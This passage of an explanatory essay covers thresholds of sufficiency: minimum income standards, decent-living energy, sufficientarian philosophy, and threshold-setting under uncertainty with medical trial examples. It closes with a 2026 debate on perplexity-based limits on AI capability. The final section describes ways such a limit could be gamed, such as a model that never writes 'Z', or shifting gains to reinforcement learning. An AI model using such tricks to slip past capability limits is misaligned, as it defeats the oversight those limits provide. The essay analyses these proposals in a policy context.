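| Childcare | £0 | £265 |
| Social and cultural life | £64 | £180 |
| Travel | £48 | £130 |
| Personal goods and services | £46 | £118 |
| Everything else | £101 | £208 |
| Total | £483 | £1,310 |

(Figures are rounded.)

After tax and benefits, a single adult has to earn £31,500 a year to afford this, and the couple £77,400 between them. Full-time work at the legal minimum wage pays £24,853.

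Most disputes about individual items barely affect the total. In 2026 the groups for working-age adults without children added a streaming subscription at £5.99 a month, partly because people without one felt left out of conversations. Housing matters far more. Earlier groups had assumed that families and pensioners would rent from a council or housing association, but the 2026 groups assumed a private landlord. This raised the earnings needed by about £3,800 a year for a couple with two children and about £7,800 for a lone parent with two. The extra rent is roughly £3,000 a year for either family. The lone parent presumably has to earn so much more to cover it because tax and benefit withdrawal take a larger share of each extra pound.

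The groups still thought social housing was good enough to live in, but they dropped it because families could no longer expect to get it within a reasonable time. The minimum income therefore rose by thousands of pounds although nobody's needs had changed, and it would fall again if councils built enough homes. This kind of income threshold covers what people must buy for themselves, given what the state provides.

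### Energy and materials for a decent life

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much energy a decent life requires, starting from a similar list by Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min. Each item on that list must meet at least one basic need without preventing others from meeting theirs. It must also be the only way to meet that need or the one that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

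They then multiplied the amount of each item by the energy needed to supply it. Four kilograms of new clothes a year, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, come to 0.4 gigajoules (GJ). About 2,100 kilocalories of food a day, at 3 kilojoules per kilocalorie, come to 2.3 GJ a year. The list also includes 15 square metres of living space per person, 50 litres of water a day, a laptop for each household of four, schools, hospitals and at least 5,000 km of travel a year. The total for 2050 averages 15.3 GJ per person a year and ranges from 13 to 18.4 GJ across countries.

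That figure assumes the most efficient technology everywhere, including replacing all the world's buildings. In *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, McElroy and O'Neill (2024) instead priced Rao and Min's list in the UK and traced the spending through the world economy as it was in 2012. They did the same for a more generous list, based on that year's minimum income standard.

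| What people consume | How it is produced | Energy per person a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decent-living list | Best technology, 2050 | 15 GJ |
| More generous version of the list | Best technology, 2050 | 24 GJ |
| Decent-living list | Less advanced technology, 2050 | 26 GJ |
| More generous version of the list | Less advanced technology, 2050 | 40 GJ |
| Decent-living list | Supply chains of 2012 | 89 GJ |
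| UK minimum income standard | Supply chains of 2012 | 165 GJ |
| Actual UK consumption | Supply chains of 2012 | 255 GJ |

The two sets of estimates measure energy slightly differently, so the ratios between them are rough, but the assumed technology seems to matter more than the contents of the list. Producing much the same list with the supply chains of 2012 takes about six times as much energy as with the best technology. Replacing the list with what the British public calls a minimum less than doubles the energy needed.

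Technology also affects how much the energy requirement differs between countries. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found a narrow range because they assumed the same advanced equipment in every country. *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* (Kikstra and colleagues, 2021) found that the energy needed per person for the same living standard varies up to fourfold.

The decent-living list requires much less work because of what it leaves out. McElroy and O'Neill calculate that it would take 26 hours of paid work a week from each worker. But the list includes no beds or cutlery, and only nine years of schooling. It also omits government, public safety, universities, childcare, insurance and the replacement of worn-out machinery and other capital. Adding these raises the figure to nearly 48 hours.

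A minimum can also conflict with an environmental limit. Providing everything on the decent-living list takes 5.7 tonnes of materials per person a year, and the list based on the minimum income standard takes 11.5. Several researchers have suggested about 7 tonnes as a sustainable level. With the supply chains of 2012, the world couldn't give everyone what the British regard as the least anyone should have and also stay within that limit. Better production could bring the British standard under 7 tonnes, so this doesn't show that the standard is too high. But we can't tell from a list of needs alone whether everyone could have enough.

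### Asking people how much they need

A quicker method is to ask people directly. For decades Gallup asked Americans to name the smallest amount of money a family of four needed each week to get along in their community. In 1977 Theo Goedhart, Victor Halberstadt, Arie Kapteyn and Bernard van Praag proposed setting a poverty line from people's answers about their own households.

Defining enough by people's perceptions is difficult because people with more money say they need more. Van Praag called this "preference drift" in 1971. Early Belgian and Dutch surveys asked people what incomes they would consider bad, sufficient or good. The answers rose by about 0.6% for each 1% rise in the respondent's own income. Simon similarly described an aspiration level that rises with success, though in these surveys it rose more slowly than income.

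Suppose the smallest income a person says they need, m, depends on their actual income, y, as follows:

m = c × y^0.6,

where c is the same for everyone with the same size of family. With c chosen so that a person on £30,000 says they need exactly £30,000, the answers are:

| Actual income | Income the person says they need |
| --- | --- |
| £15,000 | £19,800 |
| £30,000 | £30,000 |
| £60,000 | £45,500 |
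| £120,000 | £68,900 |

An average of these answers would depend on how many rich people took part. Goedhart and colleagues avoided this by using the income at which the two columns are equal, which here is £30,000. People with less than that say they need more than they have, and people with more say they could manage on less. The reasoning is that people living on about the minimum are the best judges of it.

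However, this solution is sensitive to the wording of the question. If a slightly different question raised every answer by 10%, the point where the columns meet would rise by 27%, to about £38,100, because people with higher incomes also report higher needs. In general, multiplying every answer by c multiplies that point by c^(1/(1 − 0.6)), or c^2.5. Drift can also have several causes. A household on £120,000 may have a large mortgage that it can't escape quickly, or may have forgotten how people live on less.

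The answers also change as a country gets richer. Gordon Fisher reviewed the American evidence in 1995 and estimated that the "get along" amount rose by between 0.6% and 1% for each 1% rise in the general population's income. At 1%, "enough" would be a fixed share of what other people have, and growth alone could not bring more people up to it.

The discussion groups behind the British standard deal with part of this problem. They mix people on different incomes and ask about a hypothetical person, so participants aren't defending their own expenses, such as a mortgage. As the streaming subscription shows, the groups can't remove drift that affects a whole society. They aren't meant to, because the standard defines the minimum partly as being able to take part in society as it is now.

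### How much people say they want

Economics textbooks often go further and say that human wants are unlimited. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno tested this with nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries. As Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, respondents imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. Each prize was ten times the last, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would then have made the winner the richest person in the world. All the prizes were equally likely, so choosing a bigger one involved no extra work or risk.

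Someone with unlimited wants should always take the $100 billion. The share of people who did so ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In most countries, the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less. The top prize was more popular with younger people and in countries where people accept inequality more readily.

This is good evidence that many people, when asked, can name an amount that would satisfy them. It is weaker evidence of whether more money would benefit them. Someone may turn down $100 billion because they expect it to bring kidnappers and family quarrels, which would be a turning point rather than a satiation point. The answers could also mislead in the opposite direction, because some people who chose the top prize may have had modest wants for themselves. They were more likely to say that they would use the money to help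 others.

Choices did not vary meaningfully with socioeconomic status, which seems to contradict preference drift. But the steps between prizes were too large to test this well. If the amount people want rose by 0.6% for each 1% of income, someone with twice the income would want about 52% more, which is less than a fifth of the way to the next prize on a logarithmic scale. The questions also differ, because a person imagining an ideal life can ignore their current mortgage.

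An American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991 provides a better test of whether wants keep pace with income. It listed ten goods, such as a second car and a holiday home, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes, leaving people about two goods short however much they earn. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed all 11,865 responses. They found that about a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants.

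But someone who owns all ten goods on the list can't report wanting an eleventh, so reported unfulfilled wants would tend to shrink at high incomes even if real wants never did. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, replies that Easterlin's conclusion rests on the same list, and that only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The first point is fair, but it means the survey can't settle the question for either side. The second is more useful, although a person who doesn't want "a lot" may still want somewhat more.

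Resources would still be scarce if people's wants were finite. Giving eight billion people a million dollars each would take $8,000 trillion, or roughly 70 years of the world's current output. The study undermines the claim in many textbooks that human wants are unlimited, but economists can explain why people have to choose between uses of resources without it.

### Enough as a principle of justice

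The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether some have more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. Equal shares would give everyone four units, and all ten would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save them.

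Frankfurt used "enough" to mean more than what keeps someone alive. A person has enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have, meaning they have no active interest in getting more, though they might still accept more if offered it.

The word "reasonably" matters because people's preferences drift with their circumstances. If enough were whatever people said would content them, a rich man used to luxury would need far more than a poor woman who had learned to expect little, and justice might require helping him first. Frankfurt therefore needs an independent standard for when contentment is reasonable, and he gives no way to turn that standard into an amount of money.

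In 2003 Roger Crisp based a similar view on compassion. He imagined an impartial observer whose compassion for badly off people ends once they are doing well enough. Below that level, helping people matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are and the more each gains. Any non-trivial benefit to them takes absolute priority over benefits to people above the level. Among people who already have enough, the worse off get no priority, so Crisp saw no reason to give fine wine to the rich rather than the super-rich just because the rich have less. He tentatively suggested that 80 years of high-quality life might be enough.

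In 2007, Paula Casal separated two claims in these theories. She accepted the positive thesis, that it is important for people to reach the threshold, but rejected the negative thesis, that no further principle of equality or priority applies once everyone has reached it.

Taxation shows the difference. Suppose everyone in a country has enough, some only just and others a thousand times over, and the government needs money to repair flood defences. It can tax everyone the same amount or tax the richest more, and neither would push anyone below the line. On the negative thesis, fairness gives no reason to prefer the second tax. Most people would think fairness does give a reason, and they can think so while still holding that lifting people out of deprivation matters most. The positive thesis is much easier to defend, but it doesn't make the threshold a stopping point, because it gives a reason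 to put people below the line first and leaves open what to do afterwards.

### Whether any exact line is arbitrary

Critics object that no exact threshold can matter as much as these theories require. If 100 units of well-being are enough, it is hard to see why 99 should be so different from 101.

How much damage this does depends on how the theory uses the line. Suppose the line is at 100, and a government can either lift five people from 98 to 100 or lift one person from 20 to 30. It would help the five if it wanted to get as many people as possible to the line, but it would help the one if it squared each person's distance below the line and tried to reduce the total.

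| Rule | Line at | Five people, 98 to 100 | One person, 20 to 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count people who reach the line | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Count people who reach the line | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce squared shortfalls | 100 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Reduce squared shortfalls | 101 | 40 | 1,520 |

If we count the people below the line, the result depends on exactly where the line is. Counting also favours those who need least help, much as a hospital's four-hour limit can. Squaring each person's shortfall instead favours the person at 20, as Crisp's view would, and moving the line by one unit hardly changes the result. So a theory's line can be somewhat arbitrary without making its conclusions about people well below it arbitrary.

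That doesn't help with people close to the line. If the line is at 100 and those below it have absolute priority, a modest gain for someone at 99 outweighs an enormous gain for any number of people at 101. Several philosophers have responded by using more than one threshold. Yitzhak Benbaji proposed separate lines for living as a person at all, for living without serious pain and for luxury. Robert Huseby used two, one for basic needs and a higher one for contentment. Having several lines makes it easier to say why each one matters, since starvation and discontent are different problems. But the same objection applies to any line that gives absolute priority to the people below it.

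Another reply is to make the change gradual. Liam Shields argued in 2012 that having enough changes the reasons for helping someone further but does not remove them. His view could be extended by letting the weight of a benefit fall across a range. Suppose a unit of benefit counts for 10 if the recipient is at 80 or below and 1 if they are at 120 or above, with the weight falling steadily in between. It counts for about 5.7 at 99 and 5.3 at 101, so a gain at 101 has to be only about 9% larger to matter as much as one at 99.

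This reply makes the theory hard to tell apart from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The theory still differs in that the weight it gives to benefits falls steeply over one range and stays flat elsewhere, which a defender has to justify. They could point to something that happens in that range, such as people becoming able to feed their children or take part in public life. A gradual threshold is the most defensible version for comparing people's claims. But a benefits office has to decide who qualifies, and it can reasonably pick one figure within the range, as the law does with a voting age.

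### Saturation in composite indices

Statisticians who combine several measures of well-being into one index have to turn these ideas into a formula. If they average income, health and education, a rich country can keep raising its score by getting richer, even if the money no longer improves anyone's life. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to prevent this.

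Statisticians usually do it when they convert each measure to a common scale, often from 0 to 1. They can stop the score from rising beyond a set level, take a logarithm, or use a curve such as

score = x/(k + x),

where k is the level at which the score reaches half its maximum. These choices give very different pictures of the same incomes:

| Income per head | Logarithm, capped at $75,000 | Curve with k = $10,000 | Straight line, capped at $50,000 |
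| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $25,000 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| $50,000 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1 |
| $75,000 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| $150,000 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |

The logarithmic column is the income part of the UN's Human Development Index, which starts its income scale at $100. The index's technical notes have justified capping national income per head at $75,000 for every country by citing Kahneman and Deaton's disputed $75,000 plateau. But that plateau was for household income, and a household of four on $75,000 has $18,750 per head. So even if the plateau were real, it wouldn't support the index's cap.

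A ceiling on income still holds when scores are averaged, because an income score that has stopped rising can't raise the average further. A minimum is harder to protect. If one country scores 0.5 on both health and income and another scores 0 on health and 1 on income, both average 0.5. A geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two scores, gives the second country 0, so its income can't make up for its failure in health. But a geometric mean can also impose a minimum by accident. Many indices give the worst country on each measure a score of 0, and the geometric mean then reduces that country's whole score to 0 even if its result on the measure was tolerable. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues therefore advise setting limits openly.

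They also recommend that researchers estimate saturation levels, and constants such as k, from data that follow many countries over time, instead of imposing them. This would clearly improve on borrowing a figure from a single American survey. Estimating a saturation level for income will be hard, since it remains unclear from 1.7 million reports of happiness whether a plateau exists. The estimate will also depend on the outcome researchers choose, because income might stop improving life expectancy at one level and life satisfaction at another.

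Estimation can't supply every threshold in an index, either. Data can show where extra income stops reducing child deaths, but not how many child deaths a country should regard as acceptable. A threshold of that kind has to come from an argument about needs or justice. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise agencies to publish results both with and without any threshold they adopt, so that readers can see how much the threshold affects them.

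## Setting and revising a threshold under uncertainty

A statistical agency can publish an index both with and without a threshold, but a doctor prescribing a dose or a regulator limiting a pollutant has to pick one level. They usually don't know where the turning point is, because the clearest evidence of one comes from levels beyond it.

The firm whose input did unrecorded damage of 0.25x² had its turning point at 9.3 units. Suppose it suspects the damage and knows that it grows with the square of x, but doesn't know the figure of 0.25. It pays for a study that can measure the damage to within 5 points. If the firm is using 5 units, the damage is about 6. The study can only place it between 1 and 11, so the turning point could be anywhere from 7.5 to 14.5. If the firm is using 14 units, the damage is 49, and the same study puts the turning point between 9.0 and 9.7. But the firm then has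 to operate well past its turning point, and it loses 13 points of value for as long as the test lasts.

Even then, the firm has to know how the harm changes as the number of units rises. If the harm began abruptly at 12 units, measurements below that level would not reveal it.

Agronomists can look for the turning point by putting too much fertiliser on a few small plots, which keeps the losses small. There is no spare climate or national economy to test in this way, so people who set limits on them have to guess where the turning point lies.

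### Weighing the two kinds of error

Suppose each unit of an activity adds 1 to total value up to a turning point, T, and each unit beyond T subtracts 9. The best estimate of T is 100, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20.

Raising the threshold from s by one unit gains 1 if T is higher than s and loses 9 if T is lower. The extra unit is worth allowing as long as the chance that T is higher is more than nine times the chance that it is lower. The best threshold is therefore the level with a 10% chance that the turning point lies below it, which here is 74. In general, if overshooting costs a per unit and undershooting costs b, the best threshold s satisfies

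P(T < s) = b/(a + b).

This is the solution to the newsvendor problem in operations research, in which a seller decides how many newspapers to order when an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts.

| Cost of overshooting, compared with undershooting | Percentile | Threshold if the standard deviation is 10 | Threshold if it is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50th | 100 | 100 |
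| 3 times | 25th | 93 | 87 |
| 9 times | 10th | 87 | 74 |
| 99 times | 1st | 77 | 53 |

Stopping at 74 brings an average value of 65. Stopping at the best estimate of 100 brings only 20, because the turning point is below 100 half the time and every unit of overshoot loses a lot of value. Research that halved the standard deviation would raise the best average from 65 to 82, so it would be worth up to about 17.

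The calculation assumes that each unit of error causes the same loss. But near a smooth peak, small errors in either direction cause little loss. If the loss grows with the square of the error and equally in both directions, the best threshold is the average of the possible turning points.

The threshold also depends on the belief used to calculate it. The house seller who wrongly thought that offers went up to 250 calculated correctly but never sold the house. When overshooting is extremely harmful, the threshold depends on the far tail of the belief, where evidence is thinnest. Replacing the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which has the same average and standard deviation but heavier tails, moves the threshold only from 74 to 77 at nine to one, but from 38 to 12 at 999 to one. Guarding against every possibility sacrifices even more, as with the stopping rule for artificial agents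 that gave up 10% to 44% of the reward.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that permanent harm changes the decision even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a water company could pump more from an underground reservoir for the next ten years. There is an 80% chance that the reservoir can sustain the extra pumping, in which case the company gains 10 a year. Otherwise salt water seeps in and the company loses 30 a year. The company could also wait a year for a survey that will settle the question.

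| Choice | Average total over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Pump now, if the damage would end when the pumping did | 74 |
| Wait for the survey, then pump only if it is safe | 72 |
| Pump now, if the damage would be permanent | 20 |

If the damage is reversible, the company should start pumping, because it would learn as much from a year of pumping as from the survey and earn 2 on average in the meantime. If the damage is permanent, pumping now still has a positive average value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth 52 more, because the company can still act on what it learns.

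The survey is the only reason to wait. If the company would know no more in a year than it does today, waiting would bring 18 and pumping now would bring 20. A regulator who says "not yet" because the harm is irreversible should therefore be able to say what new evidence is coming.

Stopping early can also do permanent harm. If a patient has a stroke because a doctor stopped at a cautious dose, raising the dose later can't undo it. In medicine, it is often unclear in advance whether too little treatment or too much is the deadly error.

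### Two trials with opposite results

Doctors treat type 2 diabetes partly by lowering glycated haemoglobin, the share of a blood protein with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* describes the older strategy as "the lower, the better". A British trial, the UKPDS, had supported this strategy, since patients with levels below 6% had the lowest risk of complications. Similarly, in observational studies, cardiovascular risk rose steadily once systolic blood pressure (the pressure as the heart beats) exceeded 115 mm Hg, although doctors commonly aimed only for less than 140.

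Two large American trials tested whether lower treatment targets would help patients. ACCORD, reported in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), tested a lower target for blood sugar. SPRINT, published in 2015, tested a lower target for blood pressure. In both, researchers randomly assigned patients to the usual target or the lower one.

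| | ACCORD | SPRINT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 10,251 with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease | 9,361 with a high risk of heart disease but no diabetes |
| Usual target | 7.0–7.9% | Below 140 mm Hg |
| Stricter target | Below 6.0% | Below 120 mm Hg |
| Level after a year, usual and stricter | 7.5% and 6.4% | 136 and 121 mm Hg |
| Patients with a main cardiovascular outcome, usual and stricter | 371 and 352 | 319 and 243 |
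| Deaths from any cause, usual and stricter | 203 and 257 | 210 and 155 |

Both trials ended their treatment early, ACCORD after 3.5 years because too many patients on the stricter target were dying, and SPRINT after 3.3 years because the stricter target was clearly better. Compared with the standard target, the stricter one had 54 more deaths in ACCORD and 55 fewer in SPRINT. ACCORD's result is less certain because the rise in deaths only just reached statistical significance.

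It is still unclear why the patients in ACCORD died. Dangerously low blood sugar was more common under the stricter target, and *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* notes that researchers at first linked the deaths to it. But later analyses found other predictors of death, including a glycated haemoglobin level above 8.5% at the start. In 2010 Matthew Riddle and colleagues reported that the extra deaths occurred among patients whose average level stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. If that is right, low blood sugar may not have been the main danger. The harm may have come from intensifying treatment for patients who weren't responding, in which case the turning point depended on how intensively they were treated rather than on how low their glycated haemoglobin fell.

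*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a 2023 reanalysis, even reports a benefit after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. That result depends on a statistical model of that switching, whereas the original comparison relied only on random assignment.

Other trials suggest that the best target varies between patients. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* compares ACCORD with two similar trials, ADVANCE and VADT. Strict control reduced damage to small blood vessels in all three, but none found a significant effect on its main cardiovascular outcome. In the UKPDS, whose patients had only just developed diabetes, long-term follow-up found fewer cardiovascular problems after strict control. Strict control seems to be harmful for patients in intensive care. *Evolving Pandemic Diabetic Nephropathy* cites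 a trial in which about 28% of these patients died within 90 days under strict control, compared with about 25% under conventional control.

For blood pressure, later evidence has mostly favoured the lower target. The earlier ACCORD trial tested SPRINT's two targets on 4,733 of its patients with diabetes, and *New Trends in the Diagnosis and Management of Hypertension* reports no reduction in cardiovascular events. But in 2024 a Chinese trial of the same targets in 12,821 people with diabetes found about a fifth fewer major cardiovascular events under the stricter one. ACCORD may therefore have been too small to show a benefit, rather than evidence that patients with diabetes need a different target. *Systolic blood pressure targets below 120 mm Hg* (Bergmann, Prager and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials in people at high risk and found lower mortality with the stricter target. *Review of Blood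 Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* reports that it also reduced deaths by a third among SPRINT's patients aged 75 or over, for whom doctors might have expected it to be dangerous.

SPRINT's lower target also had drawbacks. Patients assigned to it needed an average of 2.8 drugs instead of 1.8, and more of them had fainting episodes and acute kidney injury. The benefit had to be maintained too. *Long‐term mortality in the SPRINT cohort* (Jaeger, Gaussoin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier follow-up, blood pressure rose again after the trial and the reduction in deaths faded.

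Before the trials, a sensible person could have made the same argument about both metrics. But the customary target proved better for ACCORD's patients, while the lower target suggested by the observational data saved lives in SPRINT, so no general rule about caution or ambition would have set both thresholds correctly. Each trial also compared only two targets, so neither located a turning point, and SPRINT's results don't show whether 110 would be better than 120.

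### Choosing the plan that tolerates the most error

Trials like these take years and thousands of patients, and people must make many decisions without usable probabilities. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a method for such cases, and in 2011 he, Barry Schwartz and Clifford Dacso proposed it as a standard of rational choice under the name "robust satisficing". The decision-maker first sets an acceptable outcome, then picks the plan that can tolerate the largest errors in the estimates and still achieve it.

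In the earlier example, each unit added 1 up to the turning point and took away 9 beyond it. Suppose a total value of 60 is acceptable. If the threshold s turns out to be above T, the total is

T − 9(s − T) = 10T − 9s,

which is at least 60 as long as T is at least 6 + 0.9s. With T estimated at 100, a threshold of 60 tolerates an estimate that is 40 too high, and a threshold of 74 tolerates one that is 27 too high.

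| Threshold | Error it tolerates | Chance of a total of at least 60 | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 40 | 98% | 58 |
| 74 | 27 | 91% | 65 |
| 100 | 4 | 58% | 20 |

The robust satisficer stops at 60, the lowest threshold that can produce an acceptable result. Unlike the last two columns, the error column doesn't use the bell curve. A plan that still works if the turning point is lower is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the true probabilities are. So when only one quantity is uncertain, the method can maximise the chance of success without anyone estimating that chance. But it gives a lower average than the quantile rule. Someone also has to decide what result is acceptable, and choosing 80 instead of 60 would move the threshold to 80.

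Critics object that the method hides a choice of probabilities, and their case is strong when more than one quantity is uncertain. Suppose plan A fails if a turning point is more than 25% below its estimate, and plan B fails if a price is more than 40% below its estimate. In percentage terms, B tolerates more error. But if estimates of the turning point are typically off by 10% and estimates of the price by 40%, and the errors follow bell curves, A fails less than 1% of the time and B about 16%. To compare the plans sensibly, the decision-maker has to judge what size of error in one quantity is equivalent to a given error in the other, which is hard without some idea of how likely each error is. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich adds that the method searches outwards from an estimate, which is little use if the estimate is wildly wrong.

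A defender of robust satisficing can reply that roughly judging which estimates are less reliable is much easier than specifying full probability distributions. That seems fair, but it means robust satisficing still relies on crude probabilities.

### Fixed and staged thresholds

Everyone can plan around a fixed threshold, and nobody can argue it upwards each time it becomes inconvenient. But if it is set in the wrong place, it stays there. The alternative is to start low, hold that level long enough to look for harm, and go higher only if the evidence meets a standard set beforehand.

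Suppose the people in the running example start at 60 and go up by 5 each year. If harm appears in the year they pass the turning point, they will have overshot by 2.5 units on average. They lose about 22 for one year and can then step back to a level within 5 units of the best one. If they instead stop permanently at 74, they lose an average of 35 every year compared with knowing the turning point, so the staged approach is far better over a long period.

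Now suppose harm takes three more years to show. By then they have overshot by 17.5 units on average and lose about 158 a year. They can still recover if the harm is reversible, but if it is permanent, they would have done much better to stay at 74. Small steps protect people only if each one lasts long enough for the harm to appear.

Rare harms are also hard to rule out. If 300 people try a new level and none is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% limit is about three divided by the number of people). Ruling out a harm that affects one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people.

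Frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm, because random variation will sometimes look like harm or benefit. With ten reviews, each using the usual 5% standard of significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Medical trials therefore require stronger evidence at early reviews. SPRINT's independent board did this and recommended ending the treatment only after the results had crossed the agreed boundary at two reviews in a row.

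The board's independence matters as much as its statistics. Roy's machinists held back because good results would have raised their targets. A company that wants permission to go further instead has an incentive to make its results look as good as possible, so someone else should judge them.

### A proposed limit on AI capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed staged thresholds for AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

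The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and better models score lower. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had already argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a metric that developers could share. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes this passage and points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140, the log perplexity is 1 for the model that splits it into 140 tokens and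 0.7 for the one that splits it into 200.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on perplexity alone would give companies a reason to rely more on that stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, models with downloadable weights improve about half as fast as the best such models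 do overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Companies could also game a limit on how low pre-training perplexity may go, perhaps very simply. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit, even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. This reverses the usual form of Goodhart's law, because developers would hold the proxy, perplexity, steady while the capability it stands for kept rising.

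Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that evolving limits are a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since a staged threshold restrains people if they can fail the test for passing it. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, and nobody can fail the test until someone settles those points.

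Larsen and colleagues still think that a limit on perplexity would help, because it would gain time and developers could amend it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. When the limit was relaxed, companies could apply several years' discoveries at once, and the next step up would be much larger than the reviewers thought they were approving. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in training methods as well.
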